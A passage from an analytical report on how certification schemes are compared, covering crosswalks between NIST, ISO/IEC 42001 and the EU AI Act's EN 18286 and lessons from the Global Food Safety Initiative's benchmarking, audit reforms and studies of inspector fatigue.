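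Counting rows would also measure coverage poorly. The mapping marks bare headings such as "Leadership" as unrelated to any control, and a careless count would treat them as gaps. The mapping also splits the clause on risk assessment into 11 separately mapped parts but leaves clause 4.4, which covers the entire management system, as one. A row count would therefore give risk assessment 11 times as much weight as the whole system.

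The two crosswalks disagree in places. The Secure Controls Framework has a control on who may deactivate an AI system, worded much like NIST's Manage 2.4. It maps this control to ISO clause 5.3 on roles and responsibilities, but NIST's crosswalk doesn't map Manage 2.4 to that clause. Both judgements are defensible, but a hospital that relied on a single crosswalk would check only some of the relevant clauses.

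### Why links don't carry through a third document

If two schemes both have a crosswalk to NIST's framework, joining the crosswalks can show where to start a direct comparison, but it does not replace one. NIST's catalogue has a tool for joining them. For example, a requirement in a NIST publication on protecting sensitive government information relates to a control called CM-8, and so do four outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework. This gives someone comparing the two documents four places to start reading. NIST describes these links as neither verified nor authoritative, and intends them as an aid to analysis.

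Two schemes that each overlap with a shared framework may not overlap with each other. Suppose the framework requires a company to log the agent's actions and review users' complaints. If scheme A requires only the logs and scheme B requires only the review, both overlap with the framework but have no requirements in common. If both schemes instead required everything in the framework and more, they would share at least the framework's requirements, though either could still lack something that the other requires.

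Some chains of mappings are logically valid. If A includes everything in the framework, and the framework includes everything in B, then A includes everything in B. In practice, this holds only if both mappers compared what companies must do and had the same use case in mind. NIST warns that even when two requirements are labelled "equal", fulfilling one does not imply compliance with the other.

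If crosswalks list pairs of clauses without saying how they relate, chaining the pairs can link unrelated requirements. For example, a scheme's owner might reasonably map its quarterly attack tests to Measure 2.7. NIST's crosswalk pairs Measure 2.7 with the ISO entry on roles and responsibilities, so the attack tests would appear to correspond to that entry.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and Article 17 of the AI Act

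Article 17 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system, a documented set of processes for making sure their products meet the rules. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard for AI, but a certificate for it may not be enough to meet this requirement. The European Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, this is why it is not one of the Act's harmonised standards.

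EN 18286, the European standard that CEN-CENELEC published in July 2026, is meant to cover what Article 17 requires and ISO/IEC 42001 does not provide. *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026) compares the two and lists the clauses that EN 18286 adds.

| Article 17 needs | ISO/IEC 42001 provides | EN 18286 clause |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act | Nothing | 4.4 |
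| Design, verification and validation of each AI system | Requirements for processes, with optional controls | 8.3.2.1 and 8.4 |
| Procedures for managing data | Optional controls | 8.5 |
| Monitoring of each system after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance | 9.4 |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Nothing | 9.5 |
| Communication with authorities and notified bodies | Nothing | 7.3.3 |

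In this comparison, ISO/IEC 42001 partly covers three of the six needs and fully covers none. The main reason is that an ISO auditor assesses how an organisation governs its AI, while an EN 18286 auditor assesses whether the provider's processes keep each system in a defined set compliant with the Act. A supplier could earn the ISO certificate with a good general procedure for validating AI systems, yet have no validation record for the hospital's agent. EN 18286 requires evidence for each system. It also defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas the older ISO definition refers to the requirements of customers and other interested parties.

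Whether "nothing" is the right entry for serious incidents depends on whether the comparison is meant to show overlap or which requirements are met. ISO/IEC 42001 has material on communicating incidents and on external reporting, and NIST's crosswalk cites both, so "nothing" understates the overlap. It is still correct as a description of what is met, because a company can have a sensible plan for telling customers about incidents without having any process for the reports to authorities that the Act requires.

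Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap between the two standards as high for management responsibility, planning, support, document control and performance evaluation, and lowest for controls on individual products. They describe the ratings as their own assessment, and they work for the British BSI, which would gain if companies adopted both standards. Their conclusion is still consistent with the AI Office's position.

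EN 18286 has legal force because the EU's Official Journal cited it on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Authorities presume that a provider following a cited standard meets the matching legal requirements (a "presumption of conformity"). *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that this shifts the burden of evidence but doesn't remove the duty to comply.

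EN 18286 doesn't cover the rest of the Act either. Separate draft standards deal with risk management, data governance, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The public body in the example wants assurance on all the high-risk requirements, so an EN 18286 certificate would provide only part of the assurance it wants.

### How crosswalks mislead

A common mistake is to count optional controls as mandatory. Bisconti and Galisai explain that in European standards "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. A crosswalk that gives only clause titles leaves out these words and doesn't show that the controls in ISO/IEC 42001 are optional. If 6 of the 26 requirements met in the invented benchmark depend on optional controls, the scheme guarantees only 20 of the 40, or 50%. A particular certified company may still meet all 26, or 65%, but the hospital has to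 read that company's Statement of Applicability to find out.

Coverage can also depend on whether the client has high-risk systems. Naderi and colleagues estimate that a provider with none could apply about 47% of EN 18286 as written and another 37% after reinterpretation, while the remaining 16% would not apply. Two companies could therefore hold certificates against the same text, with one certificate covering considerably less than the other.

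Scheme owners often write the crosswalks to their own schemes, as Secure Controls Framework did. They know their documents well, and NIST generally recommends an owner's mapping over an outsider's. But an owner who wants recognition also benefits from overstating how closely the requirements match. NIST screens the mappings submitted to its catalogue and holds a 30-day public review, but it doesn't validate a third party's judgements about documents it doesn't own. In its submission guide, NIST tells mappers to choose the labels that maximise the strength of each relationship. This is harmless when the mapping is used to find related text, but it would inflate a score used to decide whether to drop an audit.

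European harmonised standards have a stronger check. Drafters write an annex for each standard that maps its requirements to particular provisions of the law, and independent consultants appointed by the European Commission review that mapping before it has legal effect.

Mappers now also use AI to draft crosswalks. *EU AI Act* (Saxton, 2026) maps 31 items from the Act to a framework of AI controls that Saxton also wrote. Saxton drafted the mapping with AI assistance on 9 November 2026 and reviewed it the next day. The framework directly meets 17 of the items and partly meets 13, while one is deliberately out of scope. It therefore maps to 97% of the items but directly meets 55%, an even wider gap than in the invented benchmark. Publishing both counts is good practice. The page also rates confidence as high for 26 items and medium for five, but those ratings can't replace a measured error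 rate. To measure one, experts could map a random sample without seeing the AI's answers, then compare the results. They should count false claims of "met" separately from missed matches, because a false claim can lead the hospital to skip a needed check, while a missed match only creates extra work.

Crosswalks also go out of date. NIST's AI crosswalk uses the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 rather than the published standard. It also has some numbering errors, such as using B.2.2 for "AI policy" in several rows and for "Customers" in another. The AI Act changed in July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it, so anyone relying on a mapping to the 2024 text needs to recheck the affected articles. A crosswalk should state the exact version of both documents, and its owner should review it whenever either changes. In NIST's catalogue, a mapping with major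 revisions goes through the whole review process again.

Even a current and impartial crosswalk compares only the wording of requirements. Two schemes might both require that "the company tests the agent for unsafe answers before release", and a mapper would correctly label the requirements equal, even if one scheme's auditor only read the company's own test report and the other scheme had an outside laboratory test the finished agent. A crosswalk meant for recognition therefore needs columns that record who checks each requirement, what evidence they examine, which version of the system they check, and how often they check it.

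## How food safety schemes were benchmarked

The Global Food Safety Initiative (GFSI) runs the food industry's main benchmark, which covers both what a scheme requires and how the scheme's owner supervises auditors. The benchmark has been through several versions, so there is now a record of how recognised schemes responded when GFSI raised its requirements. GFSI's complaints about the audits are also on record.

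### From food scares to the 2007 agreement

By 2000, food scares in Europe had damaged consumers' confidence, and large retailers were protecting themselves by auditing their suppliers. Each retailer used its own staff or a hired firm, so a factory that supplied several supermarkets went through several audits that covered much the same subjects. Just Food, a trade news site, names BSE ("mad cow disease") among the triggers for the Global Food Safety Initiative (GFSI) and counted more than 200 food safety standards in use worldwide in 2007.

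CIES, an international association of food businesses, founded the Global Food Safety Initiative (GFSI) in May 2000. CIES later became the Consumer Goods Forum, which still runs GFSI. The Government of Manitoba's *Global Food Safety Initiative (GFSI)* lists the reasons for its founding as growing demand for safe food, a rise in safety problems, disagreement over standards, and the burden of increasingly frequent audits on suppliers. In response, GFSI wrote a guidance document and compared existing schemes with it.

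Retailers committed to using the results after seven years of discussion. On 20 June 2007, CIES announced that Ahold, Carrefour, Delhaize, Metro, Migros, Tesco and Wal-Mart would accept a certificate from any of four schemes (BRC, IFS, SQF 2000 and Dutch HACCP) without further audits of their own. ANSI (2007), the American standards institute, still counted seven retailers that August. Later accounts, including those of the Government of Manitoba and the trade magazine Food Quality & Safety, count eight because they include the Swedish retailer ICA.

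The retailers' promise is what made recognition worth having, since a supplier saves an audit only if a buyer cancels one.

In December 2007, major retailers began to require certificates rather than just accept them, according to Food Quality & Safety. Quality Assurance Magazine's *Wal-Mart Becomes First Nationwide U.S. Grocer to Adopt Global Food Safety Initiative* describes Wal-Mart's requirement, which covered suppliers of its own brands and of foods such as produce, meat and fish. Suppliers that already hosted many audits could hope to replace them with one, but those that had never needed a certificate now had to buy one. The agreement therefore created some audits and removed others, and it isn't obvious which effect was larger.

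### Why GFSI kept several schemes

GFSI leaves each scheme owner to develop its own detailed requirements, rather than writing a single food safety standard and asking every retailer to use it.

Benchmarking was probably chosen partly because the alternative, a single standard, would have required nearly all scheme owners to give up a product they had spent years on and earned money from. Some owners also had close ties to the retailers (BRC stood for British Retail Consortium).

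Food businesses also differ a great deal. GFSI's *Benchmark Requirements Implementation Handbook* (2024) divides them into 20 categories, and a scheme's owner applies only for the categories the scheme covers. CanadaGAP, a scheme for fruit and vegetable suppliers, has one manual for greenhouses and another for other operations. In GFSI's announcement of CanadaGAP's latest recognition, the scheme's director, Heather Gale, says the recognition lets the industry use a programme "tailored to the fresh produce sector" and still satisfy customers at home and abroad.

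Competition law was probably another reason to benchmark schemes rather than choose one. The retailers behind the 2007 agreement compete with one another and buy from many of the same suppliers. If they had jointly demanded certificates from one scheme, they would have shut other schemes out of much of the market, and competition authorities tend to investigate agreements like that. A benchmark open to any qualifying scheme is much easier to defend legally.

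GFSI's current rules reflect this concern. Everyone who deals with GFSI must follow the Consumer Goods Forum's antitrust statutes, and a scheme owner whose practices restrict access to markets can't apply. An owner also can't use its scheme to expand along the supply chain, for example by certifying a bakery only if its flour comes from a mill certified under one of the owner's schemes.

GFSI has been less firm about competition between certification bodies. In its *Full Consultation Feedback anonymised* (2024), one respondent warned that a proposal to let a scheme operate with only one certification body could create a monopoly, and asked GFSI to keep the minimum at two. The recorded reply was "Agree", but the final text says that a scheme owner has contracts "preferentially" with two, which seems to leave room for one.

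### The steps to recognition

Under the current requirements (version 2024), a scheme owner has 12 months from signing a contract with GFSI to complete the process, although GFSI can extend the deadline.

To apply, the owner has to show that at least three food companies are committed to using the scheme. The scheme's certification bodies must be accredited by members of the International Accreditation Forum that have signed its agreement to recognise one another's accreditations. The owner must also have compared the scheme with the benchmark. If GFSI accepts the application, it appoints a benchmark leader to assess the scheme.

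In the document review, the scheme owner fills in a form that covers every requirement in the benchmark, citing the exact page and clause of the scheme that meets each one. The benchmark leader then rates each entry as aligned, partly aligned or not aligned, and must explain what is missing from any entry that falls short. As with many AI crosswalks, the owner writes the first draft, but here the benchmark leader has to agree with each entry before it counts.

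Next, the benchmark leader visits the owner's main office, usually for one and a half to three days, to see whether the owner follows its own rules. The leader samples audit records and looks at auditors' qualifications, the length of audits, and the owner's reports on its certification bodies. None of the steps includes a visit to a food plant, so GFSI judges audits from paperwork and relies on scheme owners, certification bodies and accreditation bodies to watch auditors at work.

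The owner has 15 working days after the visit to send a plan for correcting any problems, with an analysis of their causes. GFSI can extend this to 20 days in total. Every correction has to be complete before a scheme can be recommended for recognition. Each requirement in the benchmark is therefore a floor requirement, meaning that a scheme must meet it however well it does on the others. For example, a scheme that met 39 of 40 requirements would fail.

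GFSI also publishes the assessment report and the completed forms for four weeks of public comment. Outsiders can then challenge individual judgements, though the scheme's owner has to approve the documents before anyone else sees them. GFSI opened the consultation on JFS-C, a Japanese scheme, on 17 June 2026 and announced its recognition on 11 August.

GFSI's Steering Committee, which consists of food safety executives from retailers and manufacturers, makes the final decision. Its members try to reach consensus, and otherwise need a 75% vote. A scheme owner that they reject can appeal within 30 working days. Retailers have a good reason to want strict schemes, because they suffer if the food they sell makes people ill. Manufacturers have mixed interests, because they rely on certified suppliers but may also need certificates for their own factories.

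### Monitoring and suspension

After a scheme is recognized, the benchmark leader reviews a sample of its audit records twice a year, visits the scheme owner's office once a year, and investigates complaints. Each review must include at least five audits, so the minimum is ten a year. For a scheme with 10,000 certified sites, each audited once a year, that would be one audit in a thousand.

GFSI tells the leader to choose these audits by risk, based on factors such as the country, the auditor's history and the results of earlier reviews. This is a sensible way to find bad audits with a small sample, but it can't show how common they are. The Consumer Goods Forum's *SSCI Benchmark Requirements* (2025), a later benchmark for audits of sustainability in supply chains, has much the same sequence of corrective actions, public consultation, decision and yearly monitoring. Its monitoring includes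 a "random record review", which could also be used to estimate how often audits fall short if the selection is truly random and the sample is large enough. However, the yearly assessment can take place online, whereas GFSI treats a remote assessment as an exception.

GFSI sometimes suspends its recognition of a scheme. The Equitable Food Initiative (EFI) certifies growers of fresh produce. Retailers already accepted its certificates for responsible sourcing and pest management before GFSI recognised its food safety programme. Recognition allowed growers to satisfy several retail requirements in a single audit, according to The Packer's *Equitable Food Initiative certification receives GFSI recognition*. On 7 June 2024, GFSI suspended recognition until EFI could show that the programme met the benchmark again. EFI chose not to appeal and worked on the evidence, but later withdrew, and its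 recognition ended on 23 May 2025.

GFSI's *FAQ Document* (2024) explains that the suspension affected certificates from audits on or after 7 June. A farm audited on 6 June could keep its recognised certificate, while one audited on 8 June against the same standard got a certificate that GFSI didn't recognise. This protects farms audited earlier from the effects of a failure by the scheme owner, but it also means that buyers keep relying on those audits even if the problem that led to the suspension already existed at the time.

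When GFSI releases a new version of the benchmark, owners of recognised schemes have to apply again for every category, normally within nine months. Scheme owners also revise their own standards, and GFSI doesn't recognise certificates against a new edition until it has finished assessing that edition. In December 2024 GFSI acknowledged that this had caused difficulties for many certified sites. A site can now ask GFSI to extend recognition of its old certificate to cover the gap.

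### What GFSI asks of the scheme owner and of the food plant

The benchmark has separate requirements for a scheme's governance (Part II) and its food safety content (Part III).

| | Part II: governance | Part III: content |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | The scheme owner, its certification bodies and their auditors | The farm, factory or warehouse |
| Typical requirements | Independence, accreditation, auditors' experience, checks on certification bodies | Hazard analysis, cleaning, staff commitment, protection against fraud |
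| Where it applies | Private schemes | Private schemes and government-owned standards |

The first requirement in Part II is that scheme owners be independent. A scheme owner may not carry out certification or other conformity assessment for its own scheme, be a certification body or a group of them, or sell advice on how to pass. AIUC-1 would fail this requirement because AIUC issues the certificates itself. It would also fall short of GFSI's requirement for accreditation by an outside body.

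The scheme owner must also supervise the certification bodies. It reviews samples of their audit reports, visits their offices, tracks performance figures such as complaints, and goes through the results with each body at least once a year. Auditors need at least two years of full-time work in food safety and training in hazard analysis for their sector, and someone must watch them conduct an audit and assess them. The owner keeps a register of approved auditors, which GFSI can ask to see.

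Under Part II, the audit report belongs to the audited company, and nobody else may see it without that company's permission, according to GFSI (2024), a summary of changes to the benchmark. Unless a retailer makes access to the report a condition of buying, it will know that a plant passed but may not know what the auditor found.

Part III is based on the Codex Alimentarius, a set of international food standards, and in particular on hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). A plant using HACCP identifies what could make its food unsafe, finds the production steps where it can control each hazard, and monitors those steps. Part III also covers deliberate contamination, food fraud, and a plant's "food safety culture", meaning how its staff think about safety and behave in relation to it.

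GFSI gives no detailed guidance on how a plant should meet the content requirements, which it says would be beyond its remit. Scheme owners have to write rules clear enough for plants and auditors to follow. Two recognised schemes can therefore both require an effective cleaning programme but differ on how often a plant must swab its equipment.

GFSI compares only the content of government-owned standards with the benchmark, and "acknowledges" them instead of recognising them. Acknowledgement shows a buyer that the standard's text meets the benchmark, but GFSI does not judge how the government supervises its auditors.

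GFSI didn't recognise ISO 22000, the international management system standard for food safety, on its own, because a good text isn't enough to make a good scheme. Food Safety Magazine's *Food Safety through a Global Lens* gives three reasons for the decision. The standard didn't define the basic hygiene measures that a plant needs before it can control specific hazards, its accreditation rules differed from GFSI's, and there were problems with ownership and accountability. The last reason makes sense because ISO would not have supervised the certification bodies.

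FSSC 22000 solved these problems by adding defined hygiene measures and further requirements to ISO 22000, under an owner that GFSI can hold responsible, and GFSI recognises the scheme. ISO/IEC 42001 is in much the same position as ISO 22000 was, so a GFSI-style benchmark for AI schemes would probably accept it only as part of a larger scheme.

### How the schemes and the benchmark changed

The list of recognised schemes grew well beyond the original four. An early list from the Government of Manitoba includes FSSC 22000, the Global Red Meat Standard and a scheme for fish farming. GFSI first recognised CanadaGAP in 2010. In August and September 2024, new editions of BRCGS (formerly BRC), FSSC 22000, IFS and GLOBALG.A.P.'s farm standard met the 2020 version of the benchmark. CanadaGAP and JFS-C met version 2024 in the summer of 2026. A few schemes have left, including ASIAGAP, which its Japanese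 owner discontinued in June 2025.

Version 2024 made it easier for a scheme to apply but harder to pass. GFSI dropped the rules that a scheme must have operated for 12 months and have ten valid certificates in each category, along with a ban on owners under government control. A new scheme can now apply much earlier, but it may have few finished audits for the benchmark leader to sample, so GFSI would be judging the owner's plans more than the scheme's record.

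Most of the changes to content, by contrast, added requirements. A plant must now have a plan for assessing its food safety culture, covering at least communication, training, employee feedback and performance measurement. It also needs a documented procedure for managing changes that could affect safety, and has to verify that its cleaning works. It must have people with suitable expertise to assess hazards, fraud and deliberate contamination. Under the governance requirements, scheme owners now have to make sure that they hear about significant food safety incidents, such as product recalls, at certified companies.

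These changes reached the schemes fairly quickly. BRCGS applied for recognition of four standards against version 2024 and had to revise the rules for all of them. The revisions apply to audits from 10 August 2026, after an 11-week transition. BRCGS was one of the original four schemes, and GFSI had recognised the current edition of its main food standard only two years earlier. So the benchmark keeps weak schemes out, and raising it also made a long-established one add requirements. This can't show whether plants became safer, or whether auditors checked the new clauses as carefully as the old ones.

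Scheme owners also add requirements that GFSI doesn't ask for. *FSSC 22000 Version 7 for food safety released with limited changes*, by the certification body DNV, attributes the new version partly to the 2024 benchmark and partly to the owner's wish to support the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. It includes requirements on food loss and waste. EFI similarly offered labour and pest management requirements in the same audit as food safety. GFSI doesn't reward these additions, so they have to appeal to customers. If they do, a retailer may start asking for that scheme by name, and suppliers then lose some of the choice that recognition was meant to give them.

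A scheme owner can also offer an edition of its standard that GFSI doesn't recognise. GLOBALG.A.P. has two editions of its standard for fish farms, called SMART and GFS. In August 2024 GFSI announced recognition under the heading "SMART/GFS", then clarified ten weeks later that it did not recognise the SMART edition. Buyers could confuse the two editions as well, so they need a list that gives the name, exact edition and version of each recognised scheme.

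### Reforming the audits

By 2020 GFSI's leaders were worried about the audits themselves, and in February the board approved a reform programme called the Race to the Top. Sheward, GFSI's director at the time, described it in *Stakeholder Consultation* (2020) as a response to problems of trust and confidence in GFSI certification.

Notes from IAFP, an association of food safety professionals, report that GFSI's board had warned that audit quality, audit independence and oversight might be failing. The board also saw a discrepancy between GFSI audits and companies' own audits of the same suppliers. A slide in *GFSI Race to the TOP* (Quentin, 2021), by GFSI's senior technical manager, listed "Third party certification is failing" and "Race to the bottom" among the reasons for change, along with an ageing population of auditors and inconsistent results. Neither source gives a figure for how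 many audits were poor.

The programme had four parts:

- better training for auditors, with performance indicators for scheme owners;
- continuous self-monitoring by scheme owners;
- shared performance figures for certification bodies, to reward the best ones;
- an online platform where buyers could check that a certificate was genuine.

CQI's *Building trust in food safety auditing* describes the last two. The platform was to cover only companies that volunteered, so a certificate missing from it could still be genuine.

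These reforms fitted awkwardly with GFSI's view of its own role. GFSI (2020) wanted to improve oversight of every part of the system, but also to remain responsible for the "what" of food safety and not the "how". Yet most of the board's complaints concerned how auditors did their work. A plant can be certified to an excellent standard by an auditor who missed half of its problems, and improving the standard would not make the audit more thorough.

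The argument over auditors' education shows how hard it was for GFSI to go further. Version 2024 requires a degree in a relevant discipline, or a relevant higher education course "or equivalent". Its handbook described a bioscience degree with a focus on food, and allowed no exemption for experienced auditors without the qualifications. In the forum thread *GFSI going back to the drawing board*, a member writing as GMO complained that somebody could hold a senior food safety job and still not qualify to audit their own former staff. GMO also thought the rule would worsen a shortage of auditors, and others expected it to be hard on small companies.

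GFSI gave way on the guidance, putting the handbook on hold, but left the requirement unchanged. In a note of 10 November, GFSI (2025) explained that "or equivalent" was deliberate and that professional training and experience could count. Certification bodies judge whether an auditor's background is equivalent, under the scheme owner's oversight. This is reasonable, since a degree is a poor substitute for years of work in a food factory. But it returns a judgement about auditors' competence to the certification bodies, which employ the auditors and may be short of them.

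The same note tightened another rule, under which a scheme owner must tell GFSI within two working days about proven fraud by an auditor or certification body, or about an official recall that involves a certified company and cites confirmed illness, injury or death.

The dispute also delayed the new benchmark. GFSI only began accepting applications under version 2024 in November 2025, about a year after publishing it, and extended the deadline for recognised schemes by six months, to May 2026. It has since published new guidance, with contributions from people nominated by the scheme owners' forum. Their help should make the guidance more practical, but it also gives the owners a say in how GFSI interprets the requirements they have to meet.

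In late 2025 GFSI paused its work on auditor training, the reform aimed most directly at the board's complaint, to free resources for benchmarking and the certificate registry. The registry was still in development more than five years after the reforms began.

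## Whether recognition reduced audits and what repeated audits do to quality

GFSI's founders wanted fewer audits as well as safer food, but it is hard to find out whether the number of audits fell. It is harder because people use "audit fatigue" for two different problems. Factory managers usually mean the cost and disruption of hosting one audit after another, but the phrase can also mean that auditors get tired or rushed and miss things. Recognition helps managers directly if customers then cancel their audits, but it does much less for auditors because certification bodies can fill the free days with other clients.

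### Counting food audits

Before benchmarking, some food manufacturers hosted up to 20 food safety audits a year for their customers. That figure describes the worst cases, so the typical factory probably hosted fewer. No good series of later counts exists for comparison. A useful series would follow the same factories for years and count customer audits and certification audits separately. If it counted only customer audits, a factory that replaced ten of them with ten certification audits could report a large fall even though its staff spent just as many days with auditors.

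Indirect evidence suggests that the audit burden is still considerable. In *Why a Paradigm Shift is Needed in Food Safety Auditing* (2023), Cwikowski and Kahraman wrote that audits against GFSI-recognised schemes were increasing, and that many companies held several certificates and hosted customer audits as well. In *The Value of Food Safety Audits* (2025), when GFSI was 25 years old, they announced a survey intended partly to find out how much holding several certificates costs. Food Safety Magazine's article on the results, *Global Research Report Reveals Gaps, Opportunities in Food Safety Auditing* (2025), listed audit fatigue among the recurring concerns. Cwikowski and Kahraman founded World of Auditing, which campaigns for changes to food audits, so they have a reason to stress the problems with current audits.

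Recognition could have reduced duplicate audits even if the total number rose, because some of the new audits were at factories that had never needed a certificate before retailers required one. Customers also ask about more subjects than before. Oklahoma State University's *Food Safety Audits Frequently Asked Questions* links requests for additional audits to concerns such as animal welfare, sustainability and ethical sourcing, and notes that companies of every size now receive them. A food safety benchmark can't replace an animal welfare audit. Measuring GFSI's effect would require knowing how many audits there would have been without it, which nobody can observe.

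Airlines tried a more thorough solution. They used to assess one another's safety, with audit standards that varied from airline to airline. In 2003 their trade association, IATA, launched a single shared audit of how an airline manages its operations, partly to eliminate redundant audits. Cwikowski and Kahraman present this programme as a model for the food industry, but they don't say how many audits it saved. They mention that flying has become safer, though that had many causes besides a shared audit. IATA's task was also easier in one respect, because airlines assessing each other want to know much the same things, while a bank and a hospital buying the same AI agent don't.

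### What "accepted everywhere" promised

In 2007, retailers agreed to accept certificates in place of their own audits. A supplier who heard "once certified, accepted everywhere" could reasonably have expected its customers to stop auditing it.

GFSI later rejected that reading in its *Position on the complementary role of 3rd party and 2nd party audits* (2021), calling it a misinterpretation that had developed over time. According to the statement, a certification audit should check a supplier against common food safety standards, while a customer's own audit should cover what is particular to that customer, including product specifications, quality, product development and codes of conduct. If the supplier holds a recognised certificate, the customer shouldn't need food safety requirements of its own.

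This is a sensible division of labour, but a smaller promise than the retailers made in 2007. The slogan also changed, to "once certified, recognised everywhere" in the 2021 statement. In ISO's vocabulary, recognising a certificate is a weaker commitment than accepting it, so the new wording fits the smaller promise, though the change may be accidental.

The statement also changes the definition of success, so that customers can keep visiting as often as before if they stop rechecking food safety. Confirming that they have stopped would require reading their checklists, and the line between a permitted visit and a recheck is unclear because GFSI allows customers to raise food safety concerns during their visits.

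Some customers still have food safety requirements of their own. DNV's *Bundling Food Safety Audits* advertises audits against a "Costco Food Safety Addendum", and against addenda for McDonald's and McCormick, in the same visit as an audit against a recognised scheme. A top-up audit of this kind is much cheaper for the supplier than a separate visit, but Costco's, judging by its title, covers food safety, for which GFSI thought a certificate should be enough.

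### What BRCGS's customers reported

Lambert and Frenz (2021), in *The economic impact for manufacturing sites operating to BRCGS certification*, surveyed 451 businesses certified to BRCGS standards, asking whether they had noticed a difference, and interviewed representatives of large brands. Frenz works at Birkbeck, University of London, and Lambert is a consultant and research fellow there. The study had close ties to the scheme it assessed, since the respondents were BRCGS's customers and some of the background figures came from BRCGS's internal calculations.

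About 48% of respondents agreed that BRCGS certification had led to fewer customer audits, and just over 40% agreed that the other certificates they held had done so. This is reasonable evidence that certification spared a large minority of suppliers some audits.

The survey can't show how far the number of customer audits fell, because a factory that went from 20 to 19 and one that went from 20 to two would both have agreed with the statement. Respondents also relied on memory, and the survey had no comparison group of uncertified factories.

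The survey also doesn't show that the total number of audits fell. Of 450 questionnaires, 425 included information about the effects of other certificates, and Lambert and Frenz conclude that the vast majority of respondents held more than one certificate. Suppose a factory used to host six customer audits a year and now hosts three, plus one audit for each of three certificates. Its manager could truthfully report fewer customer audits, though the factory still hosts six audits in total. Only 17% of respondents said that certification had reduced their operating costs, and more than half disagreed. Those costs include much more than audits, but the answers don't suggest a large saving.

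The brands said they keep visiting suppliers partly because many of them have to show due diligence, and an outside certificate may not be enough. They also want to see how a factory makes their own product, which a general audit might not examine closely, and they may not want to reveal their specific requirements by putting them in a common standard. Some use the visits to advise suppliers, which certification auditors aren't allowed to do. The brands said these visits don't duplicate certification audits. Some suppliers were less happy. Seven of the 72 comments in English were about customers' audits, with complaints that they continued despite the certificate.

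The report's summary refers to "a 40% reduction in food recalls" since certification, but the data don't support this claim. The survey found that about 40% of respondents reported fewer recalls.

### What tired inspectors miss

The best evidence on auditors' attention comes from government inspections of restaurants and other food businesses. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, describe a sample of 12,017 inspections by 86 inspectors at 3,399 establishments in Alaska, Lake County in Illinois and Camden County in New Jersey. Each record identified the inspector and gave the inspection's start and end times, which was enough to reconstruct the inspector's day.

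Their statistical model compares visits by the same inspector to the same establishment, so a strict inspector or a permanently dirty kitchen can't explain the results. The model also controls for the month, the year, the time of day, the type of inspection and how often the establishment had been inspected before. Inspectors had little freedom to leave the clean restaurants until last, because they had to schedule visits by due date and location. They need evidence to cite a violation, so Ibanez and Toffel assume that inspectors sometimes miss real violations but never invent them.

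The final estimates are in the supplement to the published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*. Inspectors cited 3.73% fewer violations for each hour they had already spent inspecting that day, and 5.0% fewer when an inspection was likely to run past their usual finishing time. An average inspection lasted about an hour, so an inspector would cite roughly 7% fewer violations in the third inspection of the day than if it had been the first. About a quarter of the inspections in the sample were the third of the day or later.

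The two effects seem to have different causes. Inspectors who might finish late did shorter inspections but found violations at about the same rate per hour, which looks like hurrying. Inspectors who had already worked for several hours also did shorter inspections, but found fewer violations per hour, which looks more like tiredness. Hurrying reduced citations for less serious violations but had no clear effect on citations for critical violations, which contribute most directly to illness. Tiredness seemed to reduce both, though the evidence for critical violations was weaker.

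Inspectors also cited about 1.7% more violations for each violation they had found at the establishment they visited just before. They cited about 8% more after visiting an establishment that had clearly worsened, but visiting one that had clearly improved made no detectable difference.

According to the paper's abstract, inspectors would detect 11% more violations if the schedule effects disappeared and the effects of previous visits doubled. Part of that gain comes from making inspectors permanently as alert as they are after a bad kitchen, which a manager has no obvious way to do, so the 11% does not measure the effect of fatigue alone. The supplement estimates that the same improvement would prevent 44% of hospitalisations for foodborne illness in the United States. That estimate applies a single ratio from a study of Los Angeles restaurants to the whole country, and deserves much less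 confidence than the estimates of missed violations.

The study concerns inspectors' workload. It doesn't compare factories with one certificate to factories with four, so it can't show that overlapping schemes make audits worse. ISO/IEC 42001 audits also differ from the inspections studied, since they can last for weeks and involve a lot of reading. Still, the results suggest a risk in combined audits, a popular way to reduce the burden on companies. If an auditor covers three schemes in one visit without lengthening it, the company has less audit fatigue, but the auditor may be more tired. A scheme that accepts combined audits should set a minimum time for them. Ibanez and Toffel suggest limiting or evening out the number of inspections per day, which is often free.

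### When another audit finds more

If auditors miss things, there is a case for having several of them. Suppose each audit has a 50% chance of finding a fault in a factory. The chance that four independent audits all miss it is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so together they find it about 94% of the time. A customer asked to rely on one shared audit could reasonably object to the lower chance of finding the fault.

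Even in this calculation, each extra audit adds less than the one before. The second audit raises the chance of finding the fault by 25 percentage points and the fourth by only about 6, though both cost the same.

The calculation also assumes that a fault missed by one auditor is no harder for the next to find, which is rarely true. Suppose instead that half of all faults are obvious and half are well hidden, and that each audit finds 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the hidden ones. A single audit still finds 50% of faults, but repeating it helps much less.

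| Number of audits | Found if audits are independent | Found if half the faults are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 59% |
| 3 | 88% | 64% |
| 4 | 94% | 67% |

By the fourth audit, almost all of the obvious faults have been found, but about two thirds of the hidden ones remain. A laboratory test that finds half the faults of either kind is no better alone than one audit, which also finds 50% overall. But one audit and one test together find 75%, which is more than four audits find. These numbers are invented, but a second check is generally worth most when it works differently from the first.

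Food safety audits tend to work similarly. Wang (2023), in *Essays on Food Safety Economics*, explains that certification auditors typically spend several days at a plant, on a date or within a period set in advance. They use checklists, read documents and observe the work, but they don't test the products. A plant that can tidy up before one such audit can do the same before several. Benchmarking makes this worse in one respect, because every recognised scheme must include the same core requirements, so a hazard that the benchmark omits may be missing from all of them. The auditors also share an incentive to be lenient, because the companies they audit usually pay them.

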